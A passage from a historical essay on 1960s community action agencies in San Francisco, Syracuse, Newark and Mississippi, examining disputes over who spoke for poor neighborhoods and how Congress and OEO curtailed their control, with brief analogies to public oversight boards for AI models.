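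The coalition was breaking up by then. Peterson had argued that real influence gives a neighborhood's factions more to fight over, and San Francisco fits this argument well. The groups had stayed together while they were opposing Shelley, but once they had jobs to fill, they fought over each appointment. Ussery's side complained that the Council's executive director preferred Black professionals to neighborhood residents in hiring staff. In May Coleman fired Simmons, citing incompetence and damage to staff morale. In October a majority of the Western Addition's own board fired Ussery. They accused him of stalling on hiring and said the program had "failed to reach the poor people for whom it was intended."

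Becker and Myhill thought the militants had hoped to turn the antipoverty agency into the city's main civil rights organization, with a large Black constituency behind it. A year later the constituency didn't exist, and nobody took the threat of mass support seriously. Martin largely agrees, arguing that sit-ins and packed meetings had given these leaders their power, and that the crowds disappeared while the leaders were busy with committees. Both accounts depend on the same two observers, but the January meeting supports them. By then the people who turned up were willing to argue with Ussery, and he had few others to call on.

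### Who "the community" was

Everyone in these disputes appealed to the community, but few said who belonged to it. In *The Paradox of Community Power*, the sociologist Jeremy Levine explains why this vagueness can suit officials. He spent four years observing redevelopment politics in Boston, long after the events in San Francisco. Residents of poor neighborhoods gained standing at public meetings by speaking for "the community" and by challenging other people's right to do so, sometimes along racial lines. Because the term had no standard definition, officials could praise the community as an ideal without committing to any particular group of people. They could then treat "the community process" as a procedure to complete, while making the decision themselves.

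If a board has a list of voters, those voters can show that they voted no. But if "the community" is whoever comes to a meeting, an official who dislikes what one group says can find another group that supports the plan, and truthfully report that the community supports it.

Much the same thing had happened in San Francisco in 1964. The executive board of the local NAACP first backed Freedom House's alternative to the city's redevelopment plan. At the last minute it endorsed the city's plan, and the Redevelopment Agency used the endorsement to go ahead. As many as three thousand people may have attended a hearing in August, where residents spoke bitterly about the agency's broken promises. The chapter's president, Thomas Burbridge, resigned in protest. In December the members elected most of a dissident slate aligned with him, and his side regained control of the chapter, but the agency already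 had the endorsement.

Freedom House also had trouble speaking for the neighborhood. Many of its staff were white, and a Black activist said that residents often viewed them with suspicion when they came to the door. One resident wrote to its newsletter that the group's clean-up campaigns were humiliating.

In the Mission, it was harder still to say who the community was. The Council estimated in 1965 that a quarter of the district's residents spoke Spanish, and that most of these were Puerto Rican, Nicaraguan or Salvadoran. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights put Mexicans at slightly less than a third of the city's Spanish-speaking population, whereas they were the majority elsewhere in the Bay Area. Older Italian and Irish families were moving out. A leader who claimed to speak for "the Spanish-speaking community" would have had to represent people from a dozen countries who together made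 up a minority of the district.

A common threat did more to unite the Mission than a common origin. When the Redevelopment Agency got money in 1966 to study the district's main street, landlords and tenants both opposed it, according to FoundSF's *MCO and Latino Community Formation*. From 1967 to 1973 the Mission Coalition Organization brought several ethnic groups together on a range of issues, in what FoundSF's *Neighborhood Politics* describes as the largest popular mobilization in the city's recent history. But landlords and tenants who formed one community against demolition would probably have disagreed about rent, so a board that spoke for both in 1966 could not have assumed that it always would.

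### Capture or representation

Most representatives win with the help of some organization, so an organized group that wins control of a board has captured it only if the group's interests differ from the residents'. Those interests are hard to observe, and the best evidence is usually what happens when the group and the residents want different things.

Ussery's slate was not a case of capture, although a hundred delegates chose it and it turned away tutoring and health care for a strategy that many residents may never have heard of. When residents objected in January 1966, the board gave in. Nor is it clear that the strategy was against their interests, since people who expected the city to demolish their homes had good reason to want an organization of their own. Weissman (1978), in *The Limits of Citizen Participation*, noted that research had shown independent neighborhood groups to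 have little influence over citywide antipoverty programs, but had not established what such groups obtained for residents. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether refusing $450,000 was a bad trade, though it was probably bad judgment, at least for families who needed a clinic that year.

Ussery's removal is also hard to classify. The board members who fired him said he had neglected the poor, which would be a good reason for a board to act. But two factions in their neighborhood had been fighting over jobs for most of a year.

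Powell comes closer. If Clark's account is right, Powell thought the plan for Harlem was brilliant but demanded control because an independent agency might threaten his position. Protecting that position was in his interest, but not obviously in Harlem's. The voters could have removed him, but only by giving up a powerful committee chairman over a dispute about one agency.

Ramon Velez, in the South Bronx, is the hardest case. Beginning in 1968, he built a network of OEO-funded organizations that gave Puerto Rican neighborhoods services and jobs they needed. He used the resulting popularity to become the area's political boss, and helped elect many Puerto Ricans to city, state and federal office in a district that Jewish politicians had controlled. Edward Koch, running for mayor in 1977, called him a "poverty pimp." *War on Poverty* describes him much more kindly, as a man who turned social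 and economic success toward politics. Both could be accurate, because the same grant can pay for a day care center and win its founder votes. It would help to know whether a mother who campaigned against Velez could still get her child a place there. If she couldn't, his election victories are weaker evidence that the South Bronx wanted him.

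## Syracuse and Newark: federal money for organizing against city hall

Ramon Velez built his following in the South Bronx with grants for services. In Syracuse, New York, OEO paid for the organizing itself, and the organizers soon made the mayor one of their targets. Newark's agency mostly ran ordinary programs such as preschools and job training, but city officials came to see it as a rival government.

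### The training center in Syracuse

The Community Action Training Center was among the first groups to receive federal community action money. According to Syracuse University Libraries' *Crusade for Opportunity Records*, faculty and students of the university's adult education college founded it. Under Warren Haggstrom, students worked as organizers in the city's Black neighborhoods. Residents there had grievances about housing, because urban renewal and a new interstate highway had displaced 80 percent of the city's Black population, and officials had then segregated Black and white families in public housing.

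The center drew on the methods of Saul Alinsky, a Chicago organizer who served as one of its consultants. Alinsky ran the Industrial Areas Foundation, which had helped build the Woodlawn Organization, the group that picketed Mayor Daley's banquet. According to the Office of Economic Opportunity's administrative history, he testified in 1956 that the answer to delinquency was "community organization," a view close to Cloward and Ohlin's. An Alinsky organizer looked for a complaint people already shared, such as a landlord who would not make repairs, and helped them confront whoever could fix it, publicly and as a group. A small victory gave people a reason to stay together for a larger fight. In Syracuse, the organizers helped public housing tenants take their complaints to the housing authority.

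Time reported that an OEO-financed group also sent "jeering squads" to heckle the mayor, William Walsh, during his re-election campaign, and used poverty funds to bail out demonstrators. Time dates the campaign to 1964, which is probably a year too early, since OEO had barely begun making grants by then.

Walsh's objection is easy to understand, since he was a Republican and a Democratic administration was paying people who campaigned against him. Heckling a candidate is legal, and people who demonstrate may need bail money. But a mayor who spent a federal grant on hecklers for his opponent's rallies would have caused a scandal, and it is hard to see why poor hecklers should be an exception. The case would be somewhat different if the hecklers had been trainees acting on their own time.

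Walsh pressured OEO and the university, and the center lost its funding after a year. The organizers sent a delegation of 25 to ask Shriver for more money. When he refused, they went to the White House but failed to see President Johnson. Some of them were in the audience when hecklers shouted Shriver down at a convention of antipoverty activists in April 1966.

Closing the center did not give city hall control of the program for long. Syracuse already had another agency, Crusade for Opportunity, which had started in 1962 as the Mayor's Commission for Youth. Residents elected its neighborhood boards, which supplied the members of its citywide board. A scholar quoted by Syracuse University Libraries says it began as a mainly white body representing city hall and ended as a mainly Black one representing neighborhood residents.

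In Philadelphia, elected delegates shared their committee with the mayor's appointees. Syracuse's citywide board had no such check, so whoever won the neighborhood boards could take control of the agency. OEO ended Crusade for Opportunity's grant at the end of 1967, amid racial tension and complaints of mismanaged funds. Either could have been reason enough, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

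### The mayors' protest

Other mayors were in Walsh's position. In Cleveland, residents of poor neighborhoods marched on city hall and left dead rats on the steps to protest their housing. The country's mayors considered a resolution at their national convention in June 1965 that accused OEO of "trying to wreck local government by setting the poor against city hall." They rejected it, but according to Time, Washington had understood the message. A congressional aide told the magazine, "We've funded a monster in community action."

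Shriver replied that OEO had never said the poor needed to control the programs, and that city hall and the welfare agencies should not control them either. "It must be shared," he said. This reasonably described a tripartite board, on which public officials, private groups and representatives of the poor all had seats, but it did not answer the mayors' complaint. A mayor could accept a minority of seats on a board and still object when its staff organized demonstrations against him.

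OEO heard the opposite complaint the same month. On June 28 Herbert Hill, the NAACP's labor director, told the organization's convention that the program was an "extension of white welfare paternalism." He wanted to rescue it from social workers and from politicians who preferred it to be ineffective. The convention supported the program anyway and asked Congress for at least as much money as Johnson had requested.

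### Newark's nine area boards

Newark's agency was the United Community Corporation (UCC), a nonprofit the state chartered in August 1964. Anyone who lived or worked in the city could join, and the members elected its trustees. Its first president, C. Willard Heckel, was dean of the Rutgers law school. Cyril Tyson, its first executive director, had come from HARYOU-ACT in Harlem. He divided the city into nine areas, each of which was to have its own elected board, staff and budget.

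Rise Up Newark's *The United Community Corporation*, a history with an archive of documents, describes how organized groups took over two of these boards. Willie Wright's United Afro-American Association took over Area Board 2, in the Central Ward. The Newark Community Union Project, an affiliate of the national group Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), took over Area Board 3, in the South Ward. Tom Hayden, a project organizer, proposed that at least 51 percent of the board's members have incomes of $4,000 or less. City hall complained about the project's role, and Tyson answered that its members lived in the neighborhood and had a right to take part.

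People on every side accused others of taking over. In April 1965 Louise Patterson, a resident, complained in a statement to Adam Clayton Powell's congressional committee that ward leaders were taking over the area boards (Newark Community Union Project, *The War on Poverty in Newark, NJ*, 1965). A Newark police captain later told Congress that the Newark Community Union Project had infiltrated and seized part of the program (House Un-American Activities Committee, *Subversive Influences in Riots*). It is hard to distinguish seizing a board from turning up and winning a vote when a few dozen people can decide an open meeting.

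Area Board 3 used its position in ways that look much like the work in Syracuse, though its targets weren't always politicians. When a landlord moved to evict a tenant named Emma Gaskins, the board and the project handed out flyers in his suburb asking his neighbors to talk to him about the state of his buildings.

The boards' boundaries alarmed city hall as much as anything the boards did. The boundaries roughly followed the city's voting wards, and Tyson conceded that this made it seem as if a "parallel potentially political structure" was being built. Mayor Hugh Addonizio had told the UCC's first membership meeting that the UCC should be the program's eyes and ears, and that it would fail if it began "to think of itself as a political weight." In *Mayor's Remarks Made Before UCC*, a May 1965 address, Addonizio (1965) urged the directors to keep out of politics.

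### The council's case

Three city councilmen investigated the agency and made the officials' case in the Newark Municipal Council's *The Report of the Council Committee to Study the Anti-Poverty Program* (1965). They accused the UCC of thinking of itself as "a 2nd City Hall" without having to answer to voters. They also said Newark's was the only antipoverty program in the country that a mayor and council did not substantially control. That was an exaggeration, since San Francisco's mayor had given up his board majority in September, but elsewhere officials did appoint most board members.

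Some of their complaints were petty, such as their scorn for the agency's office furniture, but others deserved an answer:

- Tyson's contract gave him the final say over every program and over the hiring of executives. The committee asked how this fit with his public statements that the poor should have a greater voice.
- Former trustees had taken well-paid jobs in programs they had helped create. Heckel saw nothing wrong with this, and the committee called it featherbedding.
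- Many of the best-paid employees came from outside Newark.
- The city had only $18 million in unused borrowing capacity to draw on when the federal share of costs fell.
- New Jersey's constitution barred cities from giving money to private associations.

The committee concluded that Newark should run its own antipoverty programs and give the UCC nothing. Irvine Turner, one of the committee's three members, disowned the report. In 1953 he had become the first Black candidate to win office in the city. In *Minority Report of Councilman Irvine Turner*, Turner (1965) denied that the UCC was a political pressure group and pointed out that any member who ran for office had to take a leave of absence.

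The financial fear proved largely unfounded. By the fall of 1967 the UCC had brought in about $12 million, according to *Report for Action* (1968), the report of the Governor's Select Commission on Civil Disorder on that summer's riots. The council had contributed $28,503, about a quarter of 1 percent of that amount.

### The medical school and the riot

The largest dispute between Addonizio and his Black constituents was over land, not antipoverty grants. He planned to clear 150 acres of the Central Ward for a medical and dental school, which would have displaced 20,000 people, most of them Black or Puerto Rican, according to *The Riot in Newark 50 Years Ago*. Louise Epperson, who stood to lose her house, organized public meetings against the plan. The new federal housing department sided with the mayor, according to LDF's *The Newark Agreement*. So one part of the federal government backed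 the clearance while another paid for boards where residents could organize.

The choice of a school board secretary also caused anger. Addonizio wanted James Callaghan, a white man with a high school diploma, instead of Wilbur Parker, the state's first Black certified public accountant. Seventy people spoke at the board's meeting on June 26, 1967, which lasted until 3:23 in the morning. The current secretary stayed on for another year. The Governor's Select Commission on Civil Disorder concluded that the two disputes had "helped set the stage" for the riot.

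By then the police had a report that predicted unrest and blamed the UCC for it. The report relied on information from the city clerk, who had been one of the council committee's main witnesses in 1965. He alleged that Area Boards 2 and 3 planned to bring the Black Panthers to Newark, and that the "Spanish and Negro population" would revolt on June 27. The report also named Oliver Lofton, who ran the UCC's legal services project, as an accomplice. The police director, Dominick Spina (1967), sent Lofton a copy, telling him that he didn't believe the accusation against Lofton and thought Lofton might be interested in how rumors spread.

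June 27 passed without a revolt, but a riot began on the night of July 12, after police arrested a taxi driver named John Smith and a crowd gathered outside the Fourth Precinct station. A police inspector gave community leaders a bullhorn and fifteen minutes to speak to the crowd. Lofton, Robert Curvin of CORE, and Timothy Still, by then the UCC's president, tried to lead the crowd away on a march to city hall. People had begun to follow them when the police came out of the station and the first stones were thrown. The inspector said the fifteen minutes were up, but Still said the police had waited only seven or eight.

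UCC staff had also called for a demonstration the next day. Leaflets invited people to a rally against police brutality at the same station, and city officials believed that Area Board 2 had authorized them. About 300 people were watching the picket line by 7:30 that evening. Half an hour later, some of the onlookers threw rocks and bottles at the station, and the pickets ran for cover. Looting spread overnight, and early on July 14 Addonizio asked the governor for state police and the National Guard. Twenty-six people died before the violence ended.

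Police officials thought the UCC had made their job harder. The governor's commission found that the UCC's activities were not "designed to worsen the situation," and OEO reached the same conclusion. Neither body was wholly detached, since OEO had funded the agency and Lofton was one of the commission's ten members. But investigators for the federal riot commission (the Kerner Commission) found much the same. In *Newark Assignment*, Perry and Scales (1967) reported no evidence that anyone had planned the incident that set off the riot, and listed Still among those who tried to disperse the crowds.

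The same memo also partly supports the agency's critics, because it ranks the UCC first in influence among the groups "agitating or organizing" Black residents before the riot. An accompanying outline records that Willie Wright, who sat on the UCC's board, had admitted that his association was obtaining arms to defend Black residents in any future riot. Perry and Scales called their findings incomplete, and the outline includes a warning that much of its material might prove unreliable. A finding that the UCC didn't intend a riot doesn't settle whether it was wise to call a rally at the same police station less than a day after the first stones were thrown. A deputy police chief had been almost certain that the evening would end in a large disturbance.

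### What the commission found, and what OEO did

The governor's commission gave the UCC a mixed review. It credited the agency with providing more than 1,000 jobs a year and giving a forum to people nobody had heard before. It also praised the preschools and legal services the UCC funded, and Newark's deputy mayor had called the preschools the finest in the United States. But the central office was weak, and until shortly before the report, three bookkeepers kept the accounts of an organization handling millions of dollars. Only a few of the area boards had drawn in many people who weren't already active, which the commission blamed partly on interest groups that dominated some boards.

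In the commission's opinion survey, 83 percent of Black respondents in Newark had heard of the UCC. Four percent rated its work excellent, 22 percent good, 22 percent fair and 4 percent poor. The commission took this as substantial support, but the ratings add up to only 52 percent, so nearly half of the respondents seem to have given no rating. Even so, the UCC had reached far more of the public than Philadelphia's poverty elections had.

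After the riot, OEO demanded that the UCC reorganize, and sent regional officials and national consultants to work out a plan with its leaders. The agency's new executive director, L. Sylvester Odom, also came from OEO. The Crusader's *UCC Undergoes Major Changes* (1968) reported that he had headed the technical assistance branch of the national community action program. Some residents suspected that he was city hall's choice, while other UCC leaders thought he gave the agency a new chance. The commission urged Addonizio to treat a strong UCC as an asset, since no other public agency could help him communicate with the city's Black majority in a crisis. Congress had meanwhile passed the Green Amendment, which gave mayors the option of taking over their local programs.

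### Two claims to speak for the city

Few agencies fought city hall as hard as these did, but the argument they provoked applies to any public body that claims to represent people who already have elected officials.

Addonizio had won two elections, in 1962 and 1966, with a coalition of mainly Black and Italian American voters. Anyone who disliked his plans could vote against him. The UCC's citywide meetings drew 100 to 200 people, and most of Newark's roughly 400,000 residents had never voted for the UCC's trustees. If Washington pays for an organization like that, it helps one side in local politics, and local voters can't withdraw the money. Some organizers more or less agreed. Hayden called the UCC "a government for the liberals," and Junius Williams, who worked with him, remembered it as a government for people in opposition. Several UCC members later won city office, including Sharpe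 James, who became mayor.

The organizers answered that city hall had left them out. Black residents were 52 percent of the population in 1967 but only about 45 percent of the voting population, so white voters could still outvote them. Central Ward residents could vote, but that had not stopped officials from planning to demolish their homes. The UCC had not shut the mayor out, either. He had called its organizing meeting himself, then attended no board meetings for several years. The commission thought the agency had simply provided a forum for anyone, including the mayor's supporters.

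"Rival government" overstates what the UCC was. It couldn't tax, make arrests or condemn land, and the commission found no evidence that it had decisive influence on the issues that mattered most to residents. The city did not agree to take less land for the medical school until after the riot, and Rutgers University Libraries' *What Caused the 1967 Newark Rebellion?* credits community protests for that change.

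The organizers seem right that an election gives a mayor the authority to make decisions but doesn't make him the only person who can speak for the city's residents, particularly those he has ignored. The officials had a stronger case about money. Public funds can reasonably pay for a place where people meet, complain and plan, as long as the mayor's supporters can use it too. They shouldn't pay for a campaign against a candidate, so the heckling in Syracuse is much harder to defend than the flyers about Emma Gaskins's landlord. The UCC tried to draw this line with its leave-of-absence rule, but the rule didn't cover members who campaigned for somebody else. A public body with authority over an AI model's values would face a similar challenge from legislators, who could say that voters had already chosen them to make such decisions.

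Alinsky thought the mayors were worrying about the wrong thing. In 1965 he called the war on poverty "political pornography." He expected city halls and welfare agencies to control the money and use it to hire people who might otherwise have led protests. Philadelphia fits his prediction fairly well, since a few jobs there were enough to keep elected representatives friendly. Newark fits less well. The factions there were fighting in large part over jobs, and Tyson recalled an ally of Mayor Addonizio forcefully requesting some for the mayor's supporters, but more than 1,000 jobs a year did not keep the city quiet. In Syracuse the money did pay for real opposition, but only for a year, and the organizers then had to go to Washington to ask for more.

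## Mississippi: a community-run program defunded under pressure from Congress

The organizers in Syracuse lost their grant after making an enemy of the mayor. The Child Development Group of Mississippi (CDGM) had a more dangerous enemy, a United States senator who voted on OEO's budget. CDGM ran preschools under Head Start, which OEO launched in 1965 to give poor children teaching, meals and medical care before first grade.

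### Getting past the governor

Mississippi's governor, Paul Johnson, had made clear that he would veto any antipoverty program that put Black people on its board or ran integrated classes. According to *Office of Inspection*, a history of OEO's investigators, two OEO officials played a substantial part in getting CDGM funded anyway. The Act did not let governors veto grants to colleges, so OEO needed a college to receive the money. The historian Crystal Sanders explains in *Head Start and Civil Rights* that only one college in the state agreed. This was Mary Holmes Junior College, which Presbyterian missionaries had founded for Black students.

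CDGM grew out of the civil rights movement. Its first leader, Tom Levin, was inspired by the movement's Freedom Schools, according to the SNCC Digital Gateway. Within weeks of hearing about Head Start, activists in 64 communities had found 4,200 children who wanted to attend. The first people to sign up had often housed workers from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a civil rights group, or held posts in the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party. According to Friedman's *Economic Freedom*, some SNCC workers feared that federal money would bring federal control and weaken the movement.

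On May 18, 1965, OEO awarded CDGM $1.5 million to run 84 centers for 6,000 children in 24 counties. By June 1966, under a second, six-month grant of $5.6 million, CDGM was running 121 centers for 12,145 children.

### What local people controlled

Each center had a local committee, which hired the staff and oversaw the teaching. In a September 1966 booklet, the Child Development Group of Mississippi (1966) counted 945 people on these committees, about eight per center. Another 44 sat on area councils and 17 on the statewide board, and virtually all of them were poor. The poor held about a quarter of the seats on the boards of community action agencies elsewhere. CDGM published the booklet while it was asking for more money, so it shows the program at its best, but Sanders also found that residents with little formal education ran centers, wrote lesson plans and allocated federal funds.

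The jobs mattered about as much as the committee seats. CDGM had 2,272 employees, nearly all of them Mississippians. Its resource teachers earned $75 a week, up from an average of $44 in their previous work. Hattie Bell Saffold, who guided teachers in Holmes County, had weighed cotton for $5 a day and worked as a maid for $3. White employers could fire Black workers for civil rights activity, but they had no control over jobs at CDGM. Roxie Meredith had lost her job in a school cafeteria after her son James desegregated the University of Mississippi, and she had no steady work again until CDGM hired her.

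CDGM's opponents were right that it did more than teach preschool. Its committees also worked on voter registration. Willie Burns, a community organizer on its payroll, helped more than 60 people get federal farm loans and said his motto was "Sheriff in '67." A critic could fairly ask whether preschool money should pay for that work. The answer isn't obvious, because the parents and neighbors on the committees wanted better schools and also wanted to vote.

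### Senator Stennis and the accounts

Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee (Education Week, 2014), accused CDGM's employees of misspending federal money and called the program a front for Black militancy. He also wrote to ask President Johnson to forbid OEO to run Head Start through CDGM in Kemper County, where Stennis lived. Meanwhile, Klansmen vandalized centers and harassed the staff.

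According to Sanders, Stennis's charges led OEO to delay CDGM's money several times. From September 1965 to February 1966, CDGM had no federal funds, and some staff worked as volunteers. Funding resumed with the second grant, but the investigations continued.

William Phillips, who handled OEO's relations with Congress, dealt with the committee's investigators and Stennis's staff. In *Interview II*, an oral history interview, Phillips (1980) recalled allegations of corruption, misuse of funds and vehicles, and improper teaching. One charge was of a $500,000 discrepancy. CDGM replied that this was a $15,000 clerical error, according to a summary of its memo by the National Museum of African American History and Culture. CDGM's first two grants totaled $7.1 million, so the alleged discrepancy was about 7 percent of the money, and the error CDGM acknowledged was about 0.2 percent.

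Phillips, who had read all the reports by OEO's inspectors and much of what the Senate's investigators supplied, concluded that there was "some truth in some of the allegations." His examples were of poor recordkeeping. CDGM had bought large quantities of food without keeping receipts, and had paid out thousands of dollars without recording what it bought. He thought the bookkeeper might simply not have known how to do the job, and that an investigator who looked hard enough could find something to criticize in almost any program. OEO's official explanation, in October 1966, was that an investigation had found discrepancies in CDGM's finances and operating procedures. OEO suggested that CDGM could regain its funding by making changes.

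These findings were far less serious than theft, but they mattered because without receipts, nobody could check that the food had gone to children. OEO had good reason to refuse to pay for undocumented purchases and to make CDGM hire an accountant before it got another grant.

CDGM's opponents used the charges for much more than correcting its bookkeeping. Stennis thought the program was a front for militants and wanted it out of his home county, so better receipts there would not have satisfied him. According to a history published by Brown University, Mississippi officials also threatened to withdraw their support from the administration, and OEO responded by telling CDGM to give up its ties to civil rights work.

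OEO had been gentler with HARYOU-ACT in Harlem, which received only a five-week suspension for untraced spending. HARYOU-ACT had Adam Clayton Powell as its patron in Congress, while CDGM had Stennis as an opponent. One comparison can't prove that politics decided how OEO treated bad accounts. But Phillips said that officials caught between the two sides worried about how many votes OEO would lose over the controversy, and he confirmed that Stennis was using the appropriation bill as a threat.

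### The replacement board

In July 1966 OEO's senior officials met to discuss whether to renew CDGM's grant. The next month Phillips took leave and went to Mississippi without telling Shriver what he was doing. He thought Shriver might forbid the trip, and he wanted to take the blame himself if it went wrong. He spent almost a week driving around in a rented car, looking for people who could run a statewide Head Start program if OEO dropped CDGM.

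The people he met included Hodding Carter III, a newspaper publisher; Owen Cooper, the president of a chemical company; William Winter, the state treasurer; and Aaron Henry, a leader of the state's NAACP. They gave him a letter offering to take on the job. Shriver then met a delegation in Washington, and the group set up a nonprofit corporation, Mississippi Action for Progress (MAP).

On August 25, CDGM applied for $20.3 million to serve 13,500 children at 170 centers for another year. Its centers closed in early September, when the money for classes ran out. CDGM complained that OEO had chosen MAP without consulting CDGM or the communities Head Start served.

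This was deliberate. By Phillips's account, OEO wanted to give MAP its grant before CDGM's supporters could take legal action. State officials had not acted on MAP's charter application for a week or more, so Phillips telephoned the governor's office. The governor agreed to help, MAP got its charter that day, and OEO made the grant early the next week. Phillips was recalling this 14 years later, and he named the wrong governor. But he was defending the decision, so he had little reason to exaggerate the haste.

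His defense deserves some weight. MAP's board was integrated, and its grant required it to involve Black parents in every local program and meet all of OEO's other guidelines. According to Phillips, Henry had concluded that OEO would never renew CDGM's grant, and he wanted Black children to keep Head Start. Phillips thought MAP became one of the most successful Head Start programs in the country. If he was right, many children may have lost little by the change. But CDGM's committee members lost the power to run the program, and none of them had agreed to give that power to Cooper or Carter.

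### Protest and partial restoration

Some former OEO officials now campaigned against the agency. According to OEO's administrative history, Richard Boone had repeated the phrase "maximum feasible participation" so often in planning meetings in 1964 that it ended up in the bill. By 1966 he was at the Citizens Crusade Against Poverty, a private lobby that took up CDGM's cause. Jack Conway, who had been the first director of the Community Action Program, also took up the cause.

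Seventy ministers flew to Washington, picketed OEO, and threatened to withdraw their denominations' support from the war on poverty unless CDGM got a new grant. A Presbyterian official placed a full-page advertisement in The New York Times, addressed to Sargent Shriver and headlined "Say It Ain't So, Sarge." More than a hundred people signed it, including Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers.

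In December 1966, OEO gave CDGM $7.9 million for twelve months, but the Presbyterian Board of National Missions first had to promise to cover any past or future spending that OEO disallowed. Sanders argues that this promise took the force out of Stennis's charges of mismanagement, and it did remove most of the financial risk to the government. The committees, made up of poor people, could never have offered such a promise on their own.

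The new grant was 39 percent of what CDGM had asked for and, per month, about 30 percent less than its previous grant. OEO may have had little choice by then, since it had already committed money to MAP. CDGM essentially dissolved in January 1968, according to Maestra Productions' *CDGM Panel at Tougaloo Chapel 2015*. But when Mississippi celebrated 25 years of Head Start, 21 of the state's programs traced their origins to CDGM.

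### Why Shriver held firm in Louisiana

Shriver did not always give in to southern politicians. In Louisiana, he withheld antipoverty money until Governor John McKeithen replaced his appointees. The Office of Economic Opportunity also canceled a Head Start project in Baton Rouge in a dispute over segregation, according to the agency's history.

Shriver had been just as firm in Birmingham, Alabama, where a nonprofit with a biracial board applied for a grant. Governor George Wallace threatened a veto unless his supporters got control of the board. Shriver refused and made the grant. Wallace then vetoed it, which left Birmingham without an antipoverty program. According to *Office of Inspection*, the case was one of the main reasons that Congress, later in 1965, let OEO override such vetoes.

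Stennis could do more harm to OEO than a governor could. A governor could block grants in his own state, but after 1965 OEO could override him. He had no vote on OEO's budget, and he usually wanted the money for his state. Stennis could help cut the appropriation that paid for OEO's programs in every state. Shriver might reasonably have thought that sacrificing CDGM would protect hundreds of other agencies.

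Standing firm was also harder in Mississippi than in Louisiana, where Shriver only had to refuse funding. In Mississippi he would have had to keep funding a program that a powerful senator was attacking and whose records were poor enough to embarrass Shriver. OEO could be strict in Mississippi when that meant withholding money. It refused to fund the community action agency in Meridian for more than a year because the poor had too little representation on its board.

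Both explanations fit the events, and it is hard to say which mattered more because they predict the same outcome in every one of these disputes. Shriver may also have believed that MAP would run a better program. But he partly reversed his decision after churches and a major union became angry with him, which suggests that he was responding to pressure from both sides.

### How a grant can lapse while the right remains

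OEO only had to let a six-month grant run out to end CDGM's control. It did not have to repeal anyone's right to participate, remove committee members, or prove the charges in court. Once the grant ended, CDGM had to persuade OEO to fund it again, and any unresolved accusation, true or not, gave OEO a reason to wait.

OEO likewise depended on Congress for money every year. Stennis had no authority over a preschool committee in Holmes County, but he could threaten OEO's appropriation, and OEO could decline to renew the committee's grant.

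Congress strengthened the legal right to participate that same year. A 1966 amendment to the Act required that representatives chosen by the poor fill a third of the seats on each community action agency's board. MAP also had to follow every federal rule on participation. Those rules guaranteed that some Black residents would take part in Head Start, but not that the people already running it could continue. An AI developer could do the same to a public board by praising public participation, letting the board's funding expire and then paying for a friendlier one.

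CDGM's committees could still meet without a grant, and some kept their centers open. At the Pearlie Grove center in Quitman, the staff planned to teach without pay and feed the children from a garden that parents kept. They would feed the kitchen scraps to pigs and sell the pigs to buy school supplies.

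## How Congress and later presidents withdrew the power, 1966 to today

OEO ended one group's control of Head Start in Mississippi by letting a grant run out. Congress changed the terms for every community action agency when it amended the Economic Opportunity Act in 1966 and 1967. It kept the participation clause both times, and in 1966 it guaranteed the poor a share of board seats. But in 1967 it let state and local governments decide who would run the program, and in 1981 it sent the money to the states.

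### The Quie Amendment and the one-third share

Some histories of the program credit Edith Green, an Oregon Democrat whose amendment passed in 1967, with guaranteeing the poor a third of the seats on each board. LaRochelle (2023), in *A Mission Without Precedent*, instead credits Albert Quie, a Minnesota Republican, and dates the rule to 1966.

Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-794* (1966), which Johnson signed on November 8, supports the earlier date. It barred OEO from funding any agency after March 1, 1967, unless representatives of the poor made up at least a third of its board. Green's amendment repeated that minimum and added a third for public officials, which is probably why she sometimes gets credit for both. OEO had already pressed agencies for a third before the 1966 law passed, though not very consistently.

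| | 1964 Act | 1966 amendments | 1967 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for representatives of the poor | No fixed share | At least a third | At least a third |
| Seats for public officials | No fixed share | No fixed share | A third, if enough would serve |
| Who chose the agency | OEO | OEO | State or local government, subject to OEO's approval |

Quie was a critic of OEO. According to Voteview's *89th Congress > House > Vote 350*, the House voted 203 to 162 in September 1966 against a motion to replace the antipoverty bill with his substitute. The motion would also have barred the use of federal money for bail, which had reportedly happened in Syracuse. Republicans complained that year that OEO had never defined "maximum feasible participation," and a fixed share of seats gave the phrase at least one definite meaning.

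In most agencies, the rule was a gain for the poor, who had held about a quarter of board seats. It also seems to have ended the use of advisory committees as a substitute for board seats. The law required that residents of poor areas choose the representatives of the poor, but the representatives didn't have to be poor themselves. A neighborhood could choose a minister or a lawyer.

Congress also dealt with problems that had come up in particular cities. It let OEO pay residents an allowance for attending up to two meetings a month, which would have helped Philadelphia's unpaid council members. Groups that felt left out of a board could petition for seats. Before an agency could receive money, a public finance officer had to take responsibility for its accounting, or an accountant had to vouch for its system. OEO then had to check the books within three months. If OEO suspended a grant over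 bad accounts, the agency had up to six months to fix them.

OEO had been willing to go further and give mayors a veto over local projects, hoping to calm its critics. Adam Clayton Powell stalled the bill in his committee that summer, partly over the proposed veto, and Congress left it out. LaRochelle finds Powell's motives hard to determine. Powell may have wanted to protect participation, or to show his strength while members of his committee were trying to take away his chairmanship.

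Shriver asked for $3.5 billion for the whole war on poverty, but the administration reduced that to $1.75 billion and Congress appropriated $1.6 billion. Congress also began to earmark funds for particular programs. By Shriver's figures, this left community action with $66 million less than communities had spent in 1966. Earmarks could weaken the boards without changing their membership, because a board has little to decide when Washington has already chosen the activity. Congress did relax one deadline, so that the federal share of costs would fall to 80 percent in mid-1967 rather than to 50, which should have eased some financial worries in cities like Newark.

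### Model Cities

Five days before he signed the 1966 amendments, Johnson signed the Demonstration Cities and Metropolitan Development Act, which gave mayors a program of their own. The program, Model Cities, paid for rebuilding and social services in selected poor neighborhoods, eventually in about 150 cities. The Department of Housing and Urban Development sent the money to an agency that the city or county government had set up or chosen, and the elected council had to approve the plan. Congress asked for "widespread citizen participation," a phrase about as vague as the one it had used in 1964, but this time city government was plainly in charge.

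This arrangement helped residents when a mayor agreed to their request, because the mayor could often carry it out through the city departments that collected garbage, inspected buildings and zoned land. A community action board could only ask those departments to change. But residents lost an independent agency that could oppose the city. If people in Newark's Central Ward had relied on a Model Cities board to stop the clearance for the medical school, they would have been appealing to the government that planned it.

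Arnstein had advised the housing department on citizen participation before she published her ladder. She thought residents could hold delegated power in Model Cities if they had a clear majority on the policy board and real powers. But she put no Model Cities program on the ladder's top rung, because the city council kept final approval. In 1974 Congress merged the program into the Community Development Block Grant, which goes mainly to city, county and state governments.

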